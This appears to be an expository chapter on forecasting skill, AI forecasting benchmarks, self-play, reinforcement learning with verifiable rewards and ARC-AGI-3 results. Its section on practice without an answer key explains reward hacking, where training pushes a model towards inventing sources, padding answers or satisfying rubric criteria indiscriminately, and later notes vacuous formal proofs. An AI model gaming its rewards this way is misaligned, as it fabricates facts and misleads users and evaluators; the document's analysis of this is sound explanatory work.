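The project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working, so differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. Almost none of the studies of chess players or musicians could use random assignment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment.

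Some volunteers took a course in probability, lasting about 45 minutes, that taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. Others received no training. Some volunteers worked alone, while others worked in teams whose members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

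| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by about 18%. Training had a small benefit that did not appear in every cell of the table, but a measurable effect over a tournament season is still surprising for a 45-minute course. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since some people in the second year's untrained group had taken a different course the year before.

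The "superforecasters" were the 60 best performers of the first year, roughly the top 2%, whom the researchers placed together in five elite teams. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were slightly more accurate than those of untrained people working alone in the last week. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

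If the superforecasters had done well in their first year through luck, they should have slipped back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, by Mellers et al. (2015), reports that they did not in either of the next two years. However, the researchers did not assign people to elite teams at random. Some members may have been lucky in the first year and then improved because they had better teammates, a flattering title and a reason to work harder. To separate talent from the effect of the teams, the project would have had to send half of its top performers back to ordinary teams.

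The superforecasters' advantage came largely from resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Calibration is a separate skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose three of ten possible events occur. Someone who gives each of them 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42, where lower is better. Someone who gives 60% to five events, including the three that occur, and zero to the rest is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A person can improve calibration just by being less confident, but better resolution requires some insight into the particular events. Training and teamwork improved both calibration and resolution.

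### Ability, knowledge and effort

Before each season, the volunteers took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and answered questions about how they think. Mellers and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy of the 743 forecasters, leaving out the superforecasters. In the table, a positive correlation means that higher values of the factor went with better forecasts.

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Variance explained |
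|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Probability training | 0.17 | 3% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |

Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern, measured fluid intelligence. People rated themselves on actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view.

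Intelligence explained about 5% of the variance in accuracy, the same share as in chess. This is some of the best evidence on whether intelligence matters more in open-ended work, because both fields have an objective score, and it suggests no large difference. But the forecasters were a more select group than most samples of chess players. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and they did about as well as students at MIT on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Measurement error lowers the figure too. With the published reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.88, the correlation rises from 0.23 to

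0.23 ÷ √(0.71 × 0.88) ≈ 0.29

which accounts for about 8% of the variance. Correcting for range restriction would raise it further, so intelligence may well matter more in forecasting than in chess, though probably not enough to explain most of the differences between forecasters.

Accuracy correlated most strongly with the number of forecasts a person made per question, but this correlation is harder to interpret. Someone who updates a forecast in a question's last week has more information than someone who answered only in the first week. When the researchers used only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork still predicted accuracy. Frequent updating therefore helped mostly because later forecasts used newer information. More intelligent people also updated somewhat more often, so part of the benefit of intelligence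 came through effort.

Mellers and colleagues also tested whether practice reduces the importance of intelligence, as Ericsson believed. Scores on the matrices correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50, a drop that chance would rarely produce. The analysis covered only people who took part in both years, so it avoids the problem in the military studies, where the experienced workers were different people from the recruits.

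But the forecasters' experience was not deliberate practice in the strict sense, since they had no individual teacher and often waited months for a result. The last 50 questions also differed from the first 50 and may have depended less on the reasoning that the matrices measure. Teamwork could have had the same effect as practice, because a weaker reasoner can copy a good argument from a teammate. The drop supports the view that intelligence matters most to beginners, but a comparison group that answered only the late questions would have made the test much stronger.

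The tournament shows that people can practise forecasting even though its subjects keep changing. Forecasters can use the same method each time. They find similar past events, start from how often those events happened, adjust for what is different this time and revise when news arrives. A short course in this method improved forecasts on subjects as different as elections and bond ratings, which is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Pool's claim that nobody can develop a general skill. Intelligence helped forecasters, but working in a team helped them more. These results depended on IARPA supplying precise questions and scores, which intelligence analysts often lack on the job.

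### AI forecasters in 2026

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a public test of AI forecasters, on which the best language models did worse than superforecasters. The test uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts, so a model cannot have read the answer during training. By July 2026, the gap had almost closed. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

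Half of the questions come from databases, such as whether a share price or an interest rate will be higher on a certain date. A computer can look up thousands of past values, so success on these questions is weak evidence of open-ended reasoning. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too, but the systems have access to the current market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices available to it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 entrants had clearly beaten the price, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. A system that copied the market would therefore have looked about as good as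 a superforecaster.

Good Judgment also objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters made them largely alone, with little updating. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because teamwork and frequent updating were associated with greater accuracy in the original tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

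Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the same new questions each season to AI systems and to a team of ten professional forecasters, then compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer difference could easily be chance, but individual professionals still took the top four places, so the best people had not clearly lost their lead.

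The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that people and bots enter together, produced the result that attracted most attention. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as good, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, on the newsletter Telling the Future, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches. But three AIs finishing in the top five, together with AI's near-equality with a paid professional team, is hard to dismiss. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good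 human forecasters.

### How developers built the forecasters

Most developers reached this level by taking a general language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude and adding a program that leads it through a research process. Cassi's system, for instance, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. If developers had instead trained separate systems for elections, oil prices and epidemics, the result would suggest that enough narrow practice can replace general ability.

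The general model seems to matter more than the research program built around it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, reports that the choice of model was the main difference between strong and weak bots in the first four tournaments, and that simple bots using a leading model could finish in the top five. In a later season, the best research programs raised the same model's score by 5 to 11 points per question. The models themselves were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good program added about as much as nine months of progress in general models. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the September cup, beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

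Some developers train models directly on forecasting. They give a model questions that have already been resolved, reward accurate probabilities and repeat the process many times. The startup Mantic trained an openly available model this way and raised its score on a set of past questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Several other groups improved smaller models in the same way, but none of those matched the best general models of the time. Practice on resolved questions therefore improves forecasting, but mostly by helping weaker models catch up.

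Results on past questions also need more caution than results on future ones. A model may have read about the outcome during training, and a search for old news may return a page that someone has since updated. *AIA Forecaster* reports a score slightly better than the superforecasters' median on past ForecastBench questions (0.108 against 0.111 on the scale from 0 to 1), but acknowledges that some search results leaked information about the answers.

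The way these systems work suggests that they depend more on general ability than on narrow practice. Developers could use a model that already handled many subjects to forecast an Ethiopian election, without first training it on Ethiopian politics. But that general ability may itself come from an enormous amount of training. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which a forecasting score doesn't measure. The systems' advantage may also come partly from reading rather than reasoning. De Neufville describes an AI system that interpreted election results in Amharic for one cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and that people often rely on judgement because they lack the time for analysis.

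Speed of this kind may help less with the forecasts that managers most need. A company considering a price cut wants to know what its sales will be with and without the cut, but nobody can score the forecast for the option it rejects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but still thought that AI was behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

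## Training AI by practice on tasks with checkable answers

If a company never cuts a price, nobody can check a forecast of what the cut would have done. Board games avoid this problem because a program can try either of two moves, play on, and see which one wins. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this kind of practice to build AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger at Go than any earlier player, human or machine, without studying human games.

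### Self-play in board games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had started out by copying people. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that researchers trained the earlier versions to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs before having them play against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that the program repeated throughout its training:

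- A neural network takes the position on the board and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
- The program uses these numbers to guide a search. It runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on promising moves, and then chooses among the moves that the search favoured.
- Both sides play like this until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
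- The program adjusts the network, so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

AlphaGo Zero's search usually found better moves than its network's first guess, so the network had a slightly stronger player to learn from. A chess student learns in a similar way by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then checking the real one, but AlphaGo Zero found the stronger moves itself.

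Leaving out a term that keeps the network's settings small, the quantity that training reduces is

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* × log *p*

Here *z* is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move, *π* is the search's probability and *p* is the network's. If the network's estimate for a position is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the network gives two moves 50% each and the search gives them 80% and 20%, the second part is 0.69. It falls to 0.50, its lowest possible value, when the network also gives them 80% and 20%.

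AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and it later beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The larger network won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. In training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that nobody had known. Ericsson and Pool wrote that deliberate practice covers only skills that other people have already worked out. That limit applies to a student who depends on a teacher's knowledge,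 but not to a learner that can try anything and get an exact score.

Later in 2017, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how the resulting program, AlphaZero, performed against the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo and the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

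| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition a system that needs this many games is highly skilled but has very little intelligence.

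*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes their history as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence". The method did become more general, since one DeepMind algorithm learned three games with almost no changes. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had mastered chess could not play shogi, so none of the copies had general intelligence in the sense used for AI.

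AlphaZero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves exactly, recognise the end of a game and score the result unambiguously. Searching ahead with such a simulator remained important after training. When AlphaGo Zero's network played its most probable move without search, its rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

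Few activities outside games offer all this. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that learning by trial and error needs a great many attempts, struggles when the possible actions are open-ended, and depends on well-specified rewards, which are "rarely available in naturalistic settings". For example, no rulebook would let a program work out how a company's competitors will respond to a lower price.

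### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Before a language model practises any task, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage known as pretraining. The model therefore starts practice already knowing something about most subjects, instead of starting from random moves. Dupoux and colleagues class pretraining as learning from observation, and argue that it makes later learning by trial and error more manageable.

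In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. Under the typical rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a mathematical answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and a computer program earns 1 only if it passes every test. The project also rewards summaries and creative writing for meeting requirements that a program can check. A 100-word limit would be such a requirement, but a poor summary could also meet it.

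Answer checks are less exact than the rules of Go. For example, a program that compares an answer with "0.5" may reject "1/2". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, therefore requires only that the reward be "reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task".

A common way to turn rewards into learning is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced this method in 2024 under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

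advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

- Each success: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
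- Each failure: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore has to find problems the model sometimes solves, much as Ericsson's music teacher picks out what the student can improve before the next lesson.

A very weak model can barely start practising. With groups of 16 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 81% of its groups. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the figure is 1.6%, and almost all of the computing is wasted. Self-play avoids this difficulty because one player wins even when both are weak. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier for a weak model, so the first successes have to come from what the model learned in pretraining.

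The feedback is also cruder than a good teacher's. The music student learns which bar went wrong, while the model gets one number for a solution that may run to thousands of words. When an attempt fails, training makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, which is one reason models need so much practice. Progress also varies between subjects. In *GlyphBench* (2026), which compares practice on games with practice on mathematics and code, rewards for mathematics rose quickly and then levelled off, while learning to code was slower and less steady.

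### Does practice in mathematics improve other skills?

AlphaZero's chess training was useless for shogi, and Ericsson and Pool thought people cannot develop general skills either. If the same were true of language models, practising mathematics would improve only their mathematics, and developers would have to build exercises for every other field. Researchers can test this directly by giving two copies of a model different training.

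Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 20 openly available models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that did well in mathematics had improved little in other areas, but the models differed in too many ways to show why. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba. One copy practised mathematics problems and earned a reward for each correct answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's written solutions to the same problems. The table gives average scores out of 100.

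| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The "other reasoning" tests cover science, programming, planning and medical questions. (The 51.0 is the average of the four published scores. The article prints 60.0, apparently by mistake.) The language tasks include following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Practice improved scores on all three groups of tests, whereas imitation greatly lowered scores on the language tasks.

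More than half of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The average on the other three tests rose by about 10 points. Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They put it at about 80% for other reasoning, but it would be about 15% without ACPBench.

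The planning result is also doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and got 54.3 instead of 10.7. The difference probably comes from how the two teams ran or scored the test. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model on 48,000 of the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used, with about 1.6 million attempts in total. They gave the same training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

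| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

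The Qwen model improved at programming, science and planning but got worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma gained little in mathematics, got worse at science and planning, and got better at using tools. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training further raised its programming and planning scores, but its tool-use score fell to 20.6. Training on one kind of task can therefore improve other skills, but a developer can't count on it to improve any particular one.

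Cheng and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the system more likely to pick strategies that worked, including on new tasks that look similar. Suppose a system calculates step by step on 50% of new questions, tries every case on 30% and calls a software tool on 20%. Training on mathematics rewards the first two strategies. In the extreme case, it eliminates the third and keeps the ratio between the others, which rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. If a new question can be solved only by trying every case, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If it can be solved only with the tool, the rate falls from 20% to zero.

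A third study found a much larger gain in programming than either of these did. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports training a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5 to 82.9, even though the training contained almost no programming. Its score on difficult science questions stayed at 43.4.

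The model is unlikely to have learned to program from algebra. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size, that model scored only 32.9 on HumanEval before training and 87.2 afterwards. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at programming, so its starting score probably understated its ability. Training may have taught both models to use what they had already learned, or simply to give answers that the test could accept.

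Formatting doesn't fully explain the improvement, at least in mathematics. Yin and colleagues examined the smaller model's wrong answers on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%. Only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting at the start. They did not report a similar breakdown for the programming test.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

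Researchers can look for hidden ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before practising, practice may only make an existing ability more reliable. Cheng and colleagues compared how often Qwen solved problems on the first attempt with how often it solved them at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after it practised mathematics.

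| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet, a puzzle | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On the 2024 contest, practice doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt. Given enough attempts, however, the untrained model could solve 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model could solve 25. A difference of two problems is too small to prove that the model lost any ability, but the figures show that practice mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. On BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, practice also increased the number of puzzles the model could solve at all.

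Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model acquired a new strategy. Practice could have raised the model's chance of using a rare strategy from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, enough for it to appear within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that the untrained model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. However, a method that the untrained model used 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 85% of the time, so many of these methods may not have been new.

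Users benefit from reliability wherever it comes from. A program that solves a third of contest problems on the first attempt is more useful than one that needs a thousand attempts and a person to pick out the right answer. But if practice mostly strengthens what pretraining supplied, it will help least in fields that the pretraining text barely covered. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with no knowledge of Go and learned everything through play.

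Practice also has diminishing returns. Cheng and colleagues found that over much of the training, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling of computing added about the same number of points. If the first 1,000 hours of computing add 5 points, the next 5 points take another 1,000 hours and the 5 after that take 2,000. When they continued training for nearly twice as long, this rule still predicted the mathematics-only model's mathematics scores fairly well but was less reliable for programming and planning. The model trained on both mathematics and code began to level off.

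Practice in mathematics transfers only partly to other tasks, so developers also have to train models on those tasks directly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes this laborious work in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To teach a model to use a web browser, he writes, developers build many simulated environments that "let an algorithm repeatedly practice a narrow set of tasks". Ng thinks that people generalise much further from far less practice. He still expects this piecemeal method, together with the limited transfer between tasks, to produce rapid progress.

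### Practice without an answer key

A letter of condolence or a business plan has no single right answer for a program to check it against, but developers can have another model score it. This is usually a reward model, which they train on many pairs of answers where people have picked the one they prefer.

Yin and colleagues tested how much is lost by replacing an exact check with a reward model. They held the method and the number of training questions constant and varied the kind of question and the kind of reward. The last column of the table shows the share of answers in open-ended conversations that a judge model rated above a rival system's, adjusted for length.

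| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model that practised conversation, without an answer key, improved at mathematics almost as much as the one that practised mathematics. A thousand conversation prompts were enough for most of this gain. This adds to the evidence that a small amount of practice mainly brings out ability the model already has. Exact checking still worked better for the hardest contest problems, on which the mathematics-trained model scored 14.3 and the conversation-trained one 11.7.

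The exact check was much less useful for open-ended conversation, even with far more data. Another model had practised on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, and scored only 30.3. So developers can extend practice to fields without answer keys, and for conversation a reward model works better than an exact check. The order of training also matters, since the conversation-trained model's conversation score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 when Yin and colleagues gave it further practice in mathematics.

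However, the last column measures only another model's preferences. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the conversation-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The conversation-trained model still scored higher, so the improvement was not peculiar to one judge. But its size depended heavily on which model was the judge, unlike the result of a chess game.

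A model can also learn to get higher scores without doing the task better. Suppose a reward model gives 7.0 to careful answers and 7.1 to answers that add an invented source, because a source looks convincing. If four of eight attempts are careful and four add an invented source, the average is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Under GRPO, the careful answers get an advantage of −1 and those with invented sources get +1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny scoring bias into a strong push towards inventing sources. A human examiner with the same bias would do less harm, because students don't get hundreds of thousands of chances to discover it.

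Length is a common example of such a bias. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the reward model wrote longer replies as their training questions became more open-ended. On another test of conversation, the conversation-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8 after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. So padding doesn't explain the improvement, although this adjustment doesn't account for a confident tone or made-up facts.

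Written rubrics are meant to make marking more specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model marks each answer against a list of criteria. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 3 points for recommending emergency care, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. An answer that does the first and last earns 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A criterion such as "recommends emergency care" is harder to satisfy with style alone, but the model being trained could still collect points by recommending it to everyone. Someone also has to know which criteria to include, which is realistic for common medical questions, where doctors agree on a good deal, but much less so for the strategy of a company entering a new market.

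A reward model or a rubric gives quick, plentiful feedback, but such feedback can mislead, as it did when Hogarth's physician learned to trust a worthless method on hospital wards. If a marker scores business plans by how sensible they look, practice will produce plans that look sensible. To find out whether they work, someone would have to carry them out and wait. Model judges therefore help most in fields where people can recognise good work when they see it, and much less where quality becomes apparent only years later.

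### Research mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check it. If practice can work in any open-ended field with checkable results, research mathematics should be one of the first such fields where AI succeeds.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about geometric shapes. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Human referees need to check the papers without formal proofs, and they can't get through so many quickly.

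A formal proof also needs some human checking. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, a model could prove that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square. The proof would be valid but worthless, because no such number exists. A system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to produce such statements unless people or other programs examined them. Checking one statement is still far less work than refereeing a long argument, so mathematicians can verify many formal results faster than researchers in most other fields can verify theirs.

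If most of the manuscripts hold up, they will show that AI can do original work in an open-ended field with checkable results, but not that practice alone made this possible. Language models are first pretrained on broad data that includes much of the mathematics people have written down, and a mathematician reading the proofs can't tell how much came from pretraining and how much from practice. Readers also can't tell from the number of finished papers how many problems the model failed to solve. Until OpenAI releases the model, outside researchers can't test whether it does equally well on open-ended problems that have no proof checker.

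## Testing AI on unfamiliar problems and open-ended work

A language model that has practised mathematics may prove a new theorem because it reasons well, or because it has already worked through thousands of similar ones. To tell which, researchers need problems that nobody could have prepared for. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, published the first ARC puzzles for this purpose in 2019, and they stayed difficult for about five years. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on a harder second set by July 2026.

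Practice may explain part of that rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version of the test, describes how a developer could train a model this way. The model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in a hidden test are really new to it. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation's staff noticed that the model called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. This is the correct code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Moffitt's puzzle generator suggests how little it takes to produce such practice puzzles.

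### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. In one game, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

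The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that players could rely only on basic ideas, such as how objects persist, fall and bounce. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who got through the first level by luck soon gets stuck. To check that the games were novel, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The hidden ones are harder and mostly use different rules.

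The score depends on how many actions the player needs on first meeting a game:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

"Human actions" is roughly the median among the people who completed that level on their first try. An AI that takes 40 actions where people take 20 therefore scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the human figure on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

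(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%

An AI that finished all five levels at half the human efficiency would also score 25%, so a low score can mean either that a system got stuck or that it was inefficient.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that is not an average score. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. momom2, a forum commenter who read the whole paper, calls the contrast with AI "basically p-hacking", because the designers selected the games and the baseline in ways that guarantee a high human score. The accusation is harsh, since the foundation published its selection rule.

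### The scores of 2026

ARC Prize (2026) reported a frontier AI score of 0.26% when it launched the test on 25 March. The April edition of the paper lists four models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%. The table shows selected later results. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
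|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 set its record on 24 July and OpenAI's Astra followed in September. The figures for Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, come from *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that cites ARC Prize, and are for a "high" reasoning setting. At that setting, Astra scored 54.8% on the standard harness. It scored 62.7% at the maximum setting.

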